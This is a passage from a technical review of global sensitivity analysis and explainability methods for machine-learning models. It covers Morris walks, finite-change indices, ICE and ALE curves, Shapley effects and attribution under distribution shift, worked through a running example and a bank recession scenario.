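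*Activity scores* convert the directions into scores for single inputs. *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability* (Duan and Ökten, 2023) quotes a bound on the total index that uses these scores, for inputs on [−1, 1]. It gives the constant as 1/(4π²), which appears to be a mistake for 4/π². With all three directions kept, the quoted bound would put the total index of x2 in the running function below 0.06, but the actual value is 0.75.

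Duan and Ökten's own proposal applies the Shapley formula to the same table. They define the importance of a set of inputs as the sum of its νi plus the absolute average product of derivatives for every pair in the set. The Shapley formula then splits each pair's term equally, which gives

φi = νi + ½ · Σ |E[(∂f/∂xi)·(∂f/∂xj)]|,

where the sum runs over all the other inputs j. This avoids the usual sum over every subset of inputs, so the cost of scoring one input grows only in proportion to their number.

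Three of the eight parameters in a model of the spread of Ebola scored much higher by this measure than by activity scores. Duan and Ökten attribute such differences to interactions, which they say the extra terms take into account. But the extra terms don't measure interactions in the sense of non-additive effects. In the running function, the extra terms are all zero even though x2 and x3 interact strongly, so the scores stay at (1, 3, 3). In 2·x1 + x2, where nothing interacts, they raise the scores from (4, 1) to (5, 2).

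Second derivatives detect interactions. The average square of ∂²f/∂xi∂xj gives an upper bound on the share of variance that involves both inputs. For x2 and x3, the true share is 0.75, but the bound is 1.11, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 1. For x1 and x2, the bound is 0, which proves that they do not interact.

### An early comparison on machine-learning models

In 2022 it was still unclear which of these methods suited machine-learning models with many inputs. *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI* (Van Stein, Raponi and colleagues, 2022) tested ten, including Morris walks, Sobol indices, the average squared derivative, linear regression and random forests.

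In their first experiment, van Stein and colleagues used 24 standard test functions with 2 to 64 inputs and sample sizes from 128 to 32,768. They compared each method's scores at every sample size with its scores at the largest. Morris walks were the most stable. As the researchers acknowledge, this does not make them the most accurate, since a method that always returned the same number would be perfectly stable.

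Van Stein and colleagues measured accuracy on random linear functions with up to 8,192 inputs, where the coefficients gave the correct ranking. Linear regression and Morris walks were the most accurate. They note that this test favours linear regression. It favours Morris walks just as much, because every elementary effect in a linear function equals the input's coefficient, so a single complete walk recovers the whole ranking. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the methods handle interactions between inputs.

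Van Stein and colleagues left the average squared derivative out of their software because it performed relatively poorly. This is puzzling, because on a linear function it too should rank the inputs perfectly from a single point. The implementation they tested may be faulty.

They then applied Morris walks to a more realistic problem. They simulated 1,000 plants with 27,205 genetic markers each, of which 20 determined a trait, and trained neural networks to predict the trait from the markers. Ten walks took 272,060 runs. When they moved neighbouring markers together in groups of about 200, ten walks took 1,390 runs and identified much the same stretches of the genome.

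All the major peaks in the scores coincided with markers that truly mattered, but some markers that mattered scored low. The low scores may be due to the networks as much as the method, since a network that had not learned to use a marker would not respond to it. When van Stein and colleagues grouped neighbouring markers by how strongly they were correlated, the groups varied in size, and the larger ones tended to get higher scores because more inputs changed at once.

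### SensX: walks that start from one decision

*SensX* (Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal, 2026) adapts Morris walks to explain single decisions. Each walk starts at the input being explained and changes one feature at a time, in random order, until it reaches a random point in a neighbourhood around that input. A feature's score is its mean absolute elementary effect over all the walks. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on chains of models, even if some are available only through a commercial interface.

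When the neighbourhood is the whole range, the scores for the running example are (1, 0.75, 0.75) at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2.25, 2.25) at (1, 1, 1). The gradient with respect to x2 is zero at (0, 0, 0), but x2 has a positive score there because, in half of the walks, x3 has already moved away from zero by the time x2 moves.

*Sensitivity Based Model Agnostic Scalable Explanations of Deep Learning* (Aggarwal, Cogan and Periwal, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how the procedure chooses the size of the neighbourhood automatically. It changes all the features at random within ever larger neighbourhoods, records the median output for each, and picks the size beyond which the median hardly changes. By default, this takes 1,000 runs for each of 50 sizes before the first walk begins.

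The main test of accuracy used synthetic data in which the relevant features differ from one input to the next. SensX's two top-ranked features were correct for 95% of inputs, compared with 58% for the best variant of KernelSHAP or Integrated Gradients. The 2025 version included one such dataset with ten features. One feature was a switch that determined which four of the others decided the label, so two features picked at random would both have been relevant 22% of the time. The "correct" features are those that generated the labels, and a trained network may not rely on exactly the same ones.

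There were three further cases:

- **Images.** The model was a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches, with more than 150,000 input values per picture. SensX produced coherent maps and revealed a systematic bias within the patches. KernelSHAP was infeasible, and Integrated Gradients highlighted areas irrelevant to the task. In the 2025 version, changing the top 1% of values in a photograph was enough to bring a smile detector's median confidence below 50%, while a detector of eyeglasses needed 26%.
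- **Gene expression.** The models identified cell types from the activity of genes in single cells. Disturbing the genes that SensX ranked highest reduced the models' confidence faster than disturbing those that the other methods chose.
- **A composite system.** This one analysed gene activity across slices of tissue, and neither of the rival methods could run on it. SensX showed that it relied on grid patterns left over from preprocessing and was biased towards regions with little staining.

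The walks take relatively little computation, but they can still be slow. In the 2025 version, a single walk through all the values of one photograph took up to seven minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so a hundred walks could take nearly twelve hours. Aggarwal and colleagues had no theoretical rule for how many walks were enough, and advised adding batches until the scores stopped changing.

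The random end points in SensX play a similar role to a reference input, although Aggarwal and colleagues present not needing one as an advantage. The end points depend on the range allowed for each feature, which in the 2025 experiments came from the smallest and largest values in the training data, and on drawing every feature independently and uniformly within its range. For a photograph of a face, the walk leads towards coloured static. In one example this reduced the smile detector's confidence from 99% to 13%, but a camera would not produce such an image.

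## Explaining the change from one input to another

Sobol indices are the same for x1 + 3·x2·x3 and x1 − 3·x2·x3, so they cannot show whether a recession would raise or lower an applicant's score. A bank needs a method that compares two particular inputs, the applicant's details today and their details in the recession, to find that out.

### Splitting the change into parts

In *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models*, Borgonovo (2010) splits the difference in output between any two points a and b:

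φi = f(a with xi moved) − f(a),

φij = f(a with xi and xj moved) − f(a) − φi − φj.

Moving an input means setting it to its value in b, and the terms for larger groups follow the same pattern. Together, these *finite-change indices* add up to exactly f(b) − f(a). They resemble the terms of Hoeffding's decomposition, except that the other inputs stay at their starting values instead of varying over a distribution. For the move from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) they are:

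| Part of the change | x1 + 3·x2·x3 | x1 − 3·x2·x3 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| x2 alone | 0 | 0 |
| x3 alone | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction of x2 and x3 | 3 | −3 |
| All other interactions | 0 | 0 |
| Total change | 4 | −2 |

With n inputs, the full split takes 2ⁿ runs, one for each combination of moved and unmoved inputs. An analyst can get each input's *total effect*, the sum of all the terms that include it, with far fewer:

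Ti = f(b) − f(b with xi moved back).

The change in output contains all the terms when every input has moved, but only the terms without xi when every input except xi has moved. Subtracting the second change from the first therefore gives the sum of the terms that include xi. Moving each input alone from a, and moving each one back alone from b, takes 2n + 2 runs. For a loan model with 30 inputs, that is 62 runs, compared with about a billion for the full split.

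The total effects in the running function are (1, 3, 3), the same as the occlusion scores with a baseline of zero. They include the interaction twice, while Shapley values include it once. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, prove that an input's Shapley value for such a change is the effect of changing that input alone plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, which gives (1, 1.5, 1.5) here.

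Shapley values divide the interactions among the inputs, which leaves fewer numbers to read but can hide large effects. When the input changes from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, 1), the output rises from 2 to 4, and the Shapley values are (2, 0, 0). The finite-change indices show that moving either x2 or x3 alone lowers the output by 6, and that their interaction adds 12. Anyone who took the Shapley value of zero to mean that x2 has no effect would be badly wrong if x2 moved and x3 did not.

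Borgonovo applied the method to a safety model of the Advanced Test Reactor, which calculates how often a large loss of coolant would lead to core damage. The 45 inputs were the yearly frequency of the initial accident and the probabilities of 44 events, such as failures of valves and pumps. Moving all of them from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their distributions raised the frequency of core damage about 40,000-fold, to 8 in 100 million per year. The analysis took 92 runs, whereas the full split would have taken about 35 trillion.

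The effects of changing each input alone add up to only about 0.5% of the increase. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must occur together, so raising one of them barely increases the output while the others stay low. When the inputs are ranked by total effect instead of individual effect, faults in level control fall from second to ninth, and the unavailability of one deep-well pump rises from thirteenth to second. Engineers worried about all the inputs getting worse together would have focused on the wrong equipment if they had relied on raising one input at a time from the low values.

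An input can also matter little globally but a great deal for one particular change. For the Ishigami function with a = 7, b = 0.1 and inputs between −π and π, the variances listed in *Plots for XAI* (Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt, 2025) give total Sobol indices of 0.56, 0.44 and 0.24 for x1, x2 and x3, so x3 matters least globally. But when Borgonovo moved the inputs from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 2), the output rose by 2.27 and the total effects were 0.18, 0.83 and 1.36, so x3 had the largest effect on that change.

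The same formulas work for decisions. Suppose a lender approves applications with outputs above 3.5, with 1 standing for approval and 0 for refusal. Moving from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) changes the decision from 0 to 1. Changing one or two inputs is not enough, since even x2 and x3 together bring the output only to 3. The whole change in the decision therefore comes from an interaction of all three inputs, although the output itself has no three-way interaction.

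All of these runs are at corners of the box between the two points, so they can miss what happens inside it. Borgonovo also warns that if a model is not monotone, effects can cancel and make an interaction seem absent. Repeating the calculation for more pairs of points reduces this risk.

### Measuring a chosen step

Two runs are enough if the bank only wants the size of the combined effect. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, call this a *forward marginal effect*:

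fME = f(x + h) − f(x),

where h lists the step in each input and is zero for the inputs that stay fixed. Statisticians more often report marginal effects as derivatives, or for one input at a time. Scholbeck and colleagues argue for abandoning the derivatives, since people read them as the effect of a whole unit's change anyway, and extend the differences to several inputs.

The forward marginal effect is exact for the chosen step, but half the step need not have half the effect. To show how far a straight line would misdescribe the change, Scholbeck and colleagues compare the model's output on the way from x to x + h with a line joining the two end values. Their *non-linearity measure* is

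NLM = 1 − ∫₀¹ [f(x + t·h) − f(x) − t·fME]² dt / ∫₀¹ [f(x + t·h) − m]² dt,

where m is the average output along the way. A value of 1 means that the output follows the straight line exactly. A negative value means that the line fits worse than the constant m. Here are three examples:

| Function | Step | Effect | NLM | Output halfway | Line halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 3·x2·x3 | (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 2 |
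| x1 − 3·x2·x3 | (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) | −2 | 0.22 | −0.25 | −1 |
| x1 + 3·x2·x3 | (−1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, 1) | 2 | −3.24 | 0 | 3 |

The output of x1 − 3·x2·x3 rises slightly at first, to 0.08 a sixth of the way along, before it falls to −2. If a loan model behaved like this, testing it with a mild recession would give the wrong direction of change for a severe one.

Scholbeck and colleagues approximate the integrals with Simpson's 3/8 rule, which needs only a few extra model runs at points along the line unless the output fluctuates a lot. The measure assumes all the inputs change in proportion. In a real recession, people may lose their jobs well before house prices fall, and the output could then reach the same end point by a different path.

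Large steps can also end outside the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on values of x between −5 and 5, where the true relationship was y = x² plus noise. Steps of 1 gave sensible effects until they ended beyond 5, where the effects became irregular. The researchers suggest shortening such steps until they end within the range of the data. For the bank, this could mean studying a milder recession.

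Effects can cancel out when averaged over many cases. In the running function, raising x2 by 0.5 changes the output by 1.5·x3, which averages to zero. Scholbeck and colleagues instead use a decision tree to group cases with similar effects. A single split at x3 = 0 would give average effects of 0.75 above the split and −0.75 below it.

One test of this method used a model of house prices in districts of Boston and added one room to the average home in each district. This raised the predicted price by an average of $5,430, and the standard deviation of the effects was 68% of that. In one group of 113 districts, where homes were not already large and few residents had low social status, the average increase was $6,790 and the standard deviation was only 31% of it. The average non-linearity measure in this group was 0.93, so adding half a room would have had close to half the effect. The groups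 may be less reliable, since small changes in the data can produce a very different version of the tree that defines them.

### Curves over an input's range

Instead of choosing one step, an analyst can plot the output over an input's whole range. An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve does this for one case k, keeping the other inputs at that case's values:

ICE(v) = f(v, other inputs of case k).

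The *partial dependence* curve is the average of these curves over all N cases:

PD(v) = (1/N) · Σ f(v, other inputs of case k).

Three cases are enough to show the difference for x2 in the running function:

| Case | Output at x2 = −1 | Output at x2 = 0 | Output at x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0.5, x3 = 1 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| x1 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = −0.5, x3 = −1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
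| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each ICE curve is a straight line with slope 3·x3, so some rise and others fall, and their average is flat. The vertical distance between two points on a curve is the forward marginal effect for that case.

These curves also make the Sobol indices easier to picture. When the inputs are independent, an input's first-order index is the variance of its partial dependence curve divided by the variance of the output. Its total index is the average variance along its ICE curves, divided by the same output variance. For x2, the two variances are 0 and 1 and the output variance is 4/3, so the indices are 0 and 0.75.

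Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced ICE plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* with a similar example. They generated 1,000 cases in which an outcome rose with X2 if X3 was positive and fell with X2 otherwise, and trained boosted trees on them. In the partial dependence curve, X2 appeared to have no meaningful effect, but the ICE curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling. In real data on Boston house prices, the partial dependence curve for the age of homes was nearly flat. When Goldstein and colleagues shifted the ICE curves to start from the same point, some rose and others fell, differing by up to about 14% of the price range. Greater age tended to raise the predicted price in districts with larger homes and lower it in the others.

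*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that ICE plots become hard to read when there are many cases. They also change only one input at a time. An ICE plot for income shows how the effect of income differs between applicants, but not how the prediction changes when income, savings and home value all fall together.

Both kinds of curve also have a problem when inputs depend on one another. Calculating partial dependence at an income of $200,000 means assigning that income to every applicant, including those on unemployment benefit, and averaging the model's outputs. Palar and colleagues therefore consider partial dependence and ICE most appropriate for independent inputs.

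*Accumulated local effects* (ALE) avoid most of these implausible combinations. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed averaging the slope at each value v of an input over only the cases that have roughly that value, and then adding up the slopes:

ALE(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xi | xi = z] dz − constant,

where z runs from the bottom of the range to v, and the constant makes the curve average zero. In practice, one divides the range into intervals. For every case in an interval, one runs the model with the input at the interval's lower and upper ends, and averages the differences. Adding up these averages from left to right gives the curve. Since the method uses differences, it also works for decision trees.

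ALE also needs fewer model runs than partial dependence. With 1,000 applicants and 50 income values, partial dependence takes 50,000 runs, which also supply the ICE curves. ALE takes two runs per applicant, or 2,000 in total, however many intervals there are.

Apley tested ALE with the function x1 + x2², using 200 cases in which x1 and x2 were nearly equal. None of the cases had a low x1 and a high x2, and a regression tree trained on them made predictions that were far too high in that region. These errors distorted the partial dependence curve, but the ALE curve stayed close to the truth. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 new, noisy samples. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

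With independent inputs, the ALE curve for x2 in the running function is flat, like the partial dependence curve, because the slope 3·x3 averages to zero at every value of x2. If x3 instead equals x2 in half of the cases and is independent of it in the rest, the average slope at x2 = z becomes 1.5·z. The ALE curve is then 0.75·x2² − 0.25, which is U-shaped, while the partial dependence curve stays flat. Apley discusses a similar product of two correlated inputs and concludes that it is unclear which curve is more meaningful, because neither input's curve should be interpreted by itself when the interaction is so strong.

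An ALE curve does not describe any single case's path either, because it adds up small changes computed from different cases. The U-shaped curve has the same height at −1 and 1, but moving x2 from −1 to 1 raises the output by 6 for a case with x3 = 1 and lowers it by 6 for a case with x3 = −1.

### Pooling local explanations

Analysts often turn local attributions into a global ranking by calculating SHAP scores for many cases and averaging their absolute values. With the whole input distribution as background, the SHAP scores in the running function are

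(x1, 1.5·x2·x3, 1.5·x2·x3).

The ranking depends on how one combines them:

| Summary of the SHAP scores | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute value | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 95th percentile of absolute values | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Largest absolute value | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The usual summary, the average absolute value, ranks x1 first, although the total Sobol index of x2 is three times that of x1. This is because each score for x2 includes only half of its interaction with x3. If the scores included the whole interaction, the average for x2 would be 0.75. Borgonovo and colleagues mention the largest value and the 95th percentile as alternatives, and note that there is no unique way to combine local scores. They recommend comparing any such ranking with measures designed for the whole dataset.

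Sometimes the choice makes little difference. For a random forest that predicted house prices in California, Kuhlmann de Canaviri and Kuhnt found that pooled Shapley values and first-order Sobol indices both ranked median income, longitude and latitude highest. The two measures don't always agree, since the first-order index of x2 in the running function is zero.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object to requiring that importance scores add up to the variance of the output, a property many people would want. If the output is the sum of two inputs that nearly always move in opposite directions, it barely varies, so both scores would be close to zero, even though changing either input alone changes the output by the same amount. This matters most if the inputs later stop moving in opposite directions, as they might in a recession.

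Their alternative builds on ALE but accumulates the local effects along many paths through the data without averaging them first. This gives a collection of curves for each input. They use the variance of the whole collection as the input's importance, so rising and falling curves both add to it instead of cancelling. In their tests, the rankings resembled those from Shapley values when correlations were mild, were more reliable when correlations were strong, and took much less computation. The method still gives only one number per input, which doesn't show the direction of the effect.

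Borgonovo and colleagues suggest looking at the local scores before averaging them, an approach they call *glocal*. They trained a small neural network to predict the medical insurance premiums of 986 people from ten features. For each age, they took the people with the lowest and highest premiums and used Shapley values to divide the difference among the other nine features. Having had a transplant was the main reason for the higher premium, but only above the age of 30. Above 50, body weight was the second most important reason.

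They then compared everyone with an average policyholder. Age lowered premiums for people under 30 and raised them for people over 50, so averaging the signed effects would have largely cancelled them out, and averaging their absolute values would have lost their direction. However, the average policyholder does not represent a real person, because averaging the transplant feature gives a fraction of a transplant.

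A global ranking can also be wrong for a particular group. Borgonovo and colleagues used a version of the Shapley value that divides the squared difference between a person's expected premium and the overall average among the features. Averaged over everyone, these scores give each feature's share of the variance, with interactions divided equally among the features involved. Age ranked first in the whole dataset, but transplants ranked first among people aged 30 to 40. In the running example, x2 has a higher average score than x1 over all cases (0.5 compared with 0.33), but its score falls to 0.02 among cases with x3 between −0.2 and 0.2.

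A bank could combine this approach with finite-change indices. For each of 1,000 applicants, it would calculate how much the score would change from today to a recession, and how much of that change comes from each of 30 inputs, alone and through interactions. This would take 62 model runs per applicant, or 62,000 in total. Plotting the results against income or age would show whose scores fall most and which inputs account for the fall. The bank would first have to decide what each applicant's circumstances would be in the recession.

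## Choosing realistic input distributions

A bank's assumptions about a recession can affect the results of a global analysis as much as the model itself does. Suppose x3 in the running function, f = x1 + 3·x2·x3, varies only between −0.1 and 0.1, while x1 and x2 vary between −1 and 1. The product term then has a variance of 0.01, compared with 1/3 for x1, so x1 accounts for 97% of the variance in the output. If x3 also varies between −1 and 1, the variance of the product term rises to 1 and x1's share falls to 25%. An analyst who took the range of x3 from a calm year might therefore discard x2 and x3, the inputs that matter most in a turbulent year.

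Dependence between inputs can matter just as much, even when every range stays the same. If x2 and x3 are always equal, the function becomes x1 + 3·x2². The average output rises from 0 to 1, and the lowest possible output rises from −4 to −1, because the product of two equal numbers cannot be negative. The variance of 3·x2² is 0.8 and that of x1 is still 1/3, so x2 now predicts about 71% of the output variance, although its first-order index was 0 when the inputs were independent. Knowing x2 now also means knowing x3, so this percentage doesn't imply that changing x2 alone would have such a large effect.

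### Independent and conditional sampling

In the example of the moving company, a man's Shapley values depended on how the analyst drew the absent features. *Independent sampling* ignores the values of the features that are present, while *conditional sampling* draws only values that could occur together with them. If xS stands for the values that are present and X′ for the absent features, the two value functions are

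independent: v(S) = E[f(xS, X′)],

conditional: v(S) = E[f(xS, X′) | XS = xS].

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses census data to illustrate how independent sampling can create implausible inputs, such as a person who has never married but whose relationship status is "husband". The model had no such people in its training data, so its output for them may be arbitrary, but that output still affects the explanation.

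The earlier function g = f + 10·(x2 − x3)² shows how large this effect can be. When x2 and x3 are always equal, g and f have the same output, and x1 accounts for 29% of the variance. If an analyst draws x2 and x3 independently, x1's share of the variance of g falls below 1%, entirely because of inputs that never occur.

A dishonest developer could exploit this. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that use only sensitive features, such as racial background, on realistic inputs. Researchers changed the models' behaviour on unrealistic inputs only, and the sensitive features then received no credit.

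Conditional sampling avoids implausible inputs but can give credit to features that the model ignores, as it did with the man's lifting ability. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) argues that conditional sampling violates natural axioms and shows that it can be manipulated too.

It is also harder to carry out, because a dataset may contain nobody who shares a given combination of values. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) proposes training either a generative model that fills in the missing features plausibly or a separate model that estimates the value function directly from the features that are present.

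The better choice depends on whether the shift preserves the dependence between inputs. When x2 and x3 are always equal, the functions x1 + 3·x2·x3, x1 + 3·x2² and x1 + 3·x3² have identical outputs, and conditional sampling gives all three the same explanation. But if x1 is 0 and x3 falls to 0 while x2 stays at 1, their outputs are 0, 3 and 0. If a bank expects two inputs that used to move together to separate in a recession, it needs to know which function it has, and conditional sampling from past data cannot identify it.

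People's preferences are a poor guide to choosing realistic input distributions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports that analysts found explanations clearest when the method sampled each absent feature separately. This breaks even the dependencies among the absent features, which makes the problem of implausible combinations worse.

### Shapley effects

Sobol indices are also hard to interpret when inputs depend on one another. *Shapley effects* apply the Shapley formula to the variance of the output over the whole distribution instead of to a single output. For a set of inputs S, let

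c(S) = Var(E[f | XS]) / Var(f),

which is the share of the variance that one can predict from the inputs in S. With c(S) in place of v(S), the formula gives each input's average contribution to this share over all the orders in which one could learn the inputs.

Here are the results for the running function under the three distributions:

| Distribution | First-order indices | Total indices | Shapley effects |
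|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all from −1 to 1 | (0.25, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0.75) | (0.25, 0.375, 0.375) |
| Independent, x3 from −0.1 to 0.1 | (0.97, 0, 0) | (0.97, 0.03, 0.03) | (0.97, 0.015, 0.015) |
| x2 and x3 always equal | (0.29, 0.71, 0.71) | (0.29, 0, 0) | (0.29, 0.35, 0.35) |

In the last row, the first-order indices add up to 1.71, although each is supposed to be a share of the same variance. The total indices of x2 and x3 are both zero because each input determines the other. An analyst could therefore drop either one but not both. The Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to one, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes.

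Iooss and Prieur (2017) explain in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that the method divides up whatever a group of inputs contributes jointly, whether through correlation or interaction. This makes the scores easy to add up, but they don't show which of the two they come from. The effect of x2 is 0.375 in the first row and 0.35 in the last, but the first number comes entirely from an interaction and the second from information that x2 shares with x3. Shapley effects also give credit to inputs that the function ignores. In the first row, an unused copy of x1 would receive half of x1's 0.25.

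Another way to divide the credit uses knowledge of which inputs cause which. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to a relay race in which one runner hands over the baton late and the next loses more time. The second runner's *intrinsic contribution* is only the extra delay. In the running example, if x3 copies x2, x2 gets the whole 71% and x3 gets nothing, but if x2 copies x3, the split is reversed. The data look the same in both cases, so the method needs a causal graph from another source. Saha and colleagues also assume that the graph omits no common causes of the inputs, which would be hard to defend for job losses and house prices.

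### Why rankings of correlated inputs are unstable

Different training runs can produce different functions from the same data. If x2 and x3 were always equal in the training data, one run might yield x1 + 3·x2² and another x1 + 3·x3². Both would be equally accurate, even though they use different sets of inputs.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about three properties of a feature ranking:

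- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a higher importance score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must place one of two such features, x2 and x3, above the other, say x2 above x3. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for every model. But for a model that scores x3 higher, a faithful ranking must place x3 above x2, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

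The proof is short because its assumption is strong, so its practical relevance depends on how often that assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds whenever the correlated features are interchangeable in the data and training is random, with no built-in preference for one of them. Two retrained models then disagree half of the time about which feature matters more. Caraker and colleagues also found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

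Real features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone does not determine how unstable a ranking is. In a simulated credit example, 28% of the reasons for refusal changed from one model to another at a correlation of 0.9, none changed at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, and 20% changed at 0.3. Caraker and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much the features mattered. It is less clear how large a difference is needed, because for a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9, one of their tables gives a disagreement rate of 48% and another gives zero.

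Their formula for how unequally a model uses two similar features is also only approximate. It predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, gradient-boosted trees will use one feature about 5.3 times as often as the other, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. In random forests, where each tree is trained separately, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

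Conditional sampling does not avoid the theorem if the two features have equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. If the features are exact copies, it produces a tie, which means giving up completeness. Caraker and colleagues recommend doing this deliberately, by training at least 25 models, averaging their SHAP scores and using a statistical test to decide which features to report as tied. A lender could then tell a refused applicant that income and debt-to-income ratio were jointly the main reasons.

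The average describes what the training procedure tends to learn, but the applicant's refusal came from one particular model. The theorem does not rule out a faithful and complete ranking for that model. The reasons for the refusal stay the same as long as the lender keeps using that model, though they may well differ in a retrained version.

### Ways to build a realistic shift

Data from another time or place automatically contain realistic dependencies between inputs. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* studies a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to assess patients' risks. The researchers catalogued how the model's inputs had changed and noted that the changes probably happened together. For example, when patients' use of health care changes, their access to laboratory tests may also change, which alters the distribution of test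 results.

A large shift in the inputs does not always reduce accuracy. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), at least one feature in each later period of a fraud dataset had a substantially different distribution from the training period, but a random forest showed no statistically significant drop in performance. An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* tested the transfer of a clinical model from community hospitals to academic ones. For patients aged 65 or older, the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), fell by 0.05. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07, but the AUPRC, which depends more on how many of the flagged patients are true cases, fell by 0.26.

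If a bank's data doesn't include a past recession, the bank can give more weight to applicants who resemble those it expects in a recession. Suppose 10% of last year's applicants were unemployed and the scenario calls for 20%. Counting each unemployed applicant twice and each of the others 0.89 times raises the share to 20%. Each applicant's record stays the same, so the reweighting creates no impossible combinations of employment status, savings, debts and home value.

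Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, generalise this to many features. They look for weights that match chosen statistics of the new population while staying as close as possible to equal. The weight of person i is

λi = exp(ξ·Φ(xi)) / Σ exp(ξ·Φ(xj)),

where Φ lists the statistics to match, such as whether the person is unemployed, and the coefficients ξ make the weighted averages come out right. In practice, Amoukou and colleagues divide each feature, and the model's prediction, into ten bins and match the share of people in each bin. They use the weighted data to estimate how accurate the model will be on new people whose outcomes are not yet known.

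Reweighting can't create people who are missing from the data. If nobody last year had as little income as the scenario requires on average, no set of weights will reach that average. Matching the features one by one also leaves most of the dependence between them unchanged, but a recession may make job losses and falling home values coincide more often. Amoukou and colleagues note that the problem has no solution if the new population can differ from the old one in any way.

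Simulators can produce conditions that are missing from the data. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tests driving models in scenes that vary by setting, season, weather, time of day and the cars or animals present. The first four factors have 2 · 4 · 3 · 2 = 48 combinations. Changing the factors together can reveal interactions, for example between rain and darkness, but some combinations, such as snow in summer, are unrealistic. An analyst who wants an average over realistic conditions therefore has to decide how often each combination occurs.

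Simulated scenes may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the model. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) checked this by rebuilding computer-generated scenes in a real car, with a doll in place of a baby. The model's performance on the simulated and real scenes agreed in 89% of 53 pairs of images. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and only three people posed for the photographs.

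Another option is to edit real images with a generative model. *The Constant Eye* (2026) took 2,304 driving scenarios and made ten versions of each, including heavy rain, snow, dusk and motion blur, while keeping the road layout almost unchanged. If a driving model plans a different route in one of these versions, the cause is almost certainly the appearance of the scene. But real snow also makes roads slippery and other drivers more cautious, so the edited images represent only part of what changes when it snows.

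Generated images can introduce an unintended shift. *CNS-Bench* (2025) generates images with gradually stronger changes, such as snow or fog, which can show where a classifier begins to fail. But classifiers were already less accurate on the generator's ordinary images, before anyone added these changes. *CNS-Bench* therefore uses a generator adjusted to match the original photographs more closely, and filters the results. Without such a step, a researcher could easily mistake errors caused by the generator for effects of the weather. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) nevertheless describes evidence that synthetic test data can improve performance estimates for small subgroups that have little real test data.

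### Tracing a change in accuracy to its causes

A model can become less accurate because its inputs have changed, because the same inputs now lead to different outcomes, or both. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates these two causes by comparing the model's accuracy on kinds of cases that appear in both the old and new data. The difference measures the effect of changed outcomes, and the rest of the drop comes from cases that became more or less common. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) further divides each part among individual variables.

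*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide a change in a model's performance among the parts of the process that generates the data. Each part is a player, and the value of a set of players is how much performance would have changed if only those parts had changed.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, extend this approach to brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. Their model marks damaged areas, or lesions, and its measured accuracy can fall at a new hospital for at least two reasons. The scanner may produce different images, or the experts who supply the correct answers may draw the lesions differently. If Δ is the drop in accuracy when only the named parts change, the share due to the experts is

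φ(experts) = ½ · [Δ(experts) + Δ(both) − Δ(scanner)].

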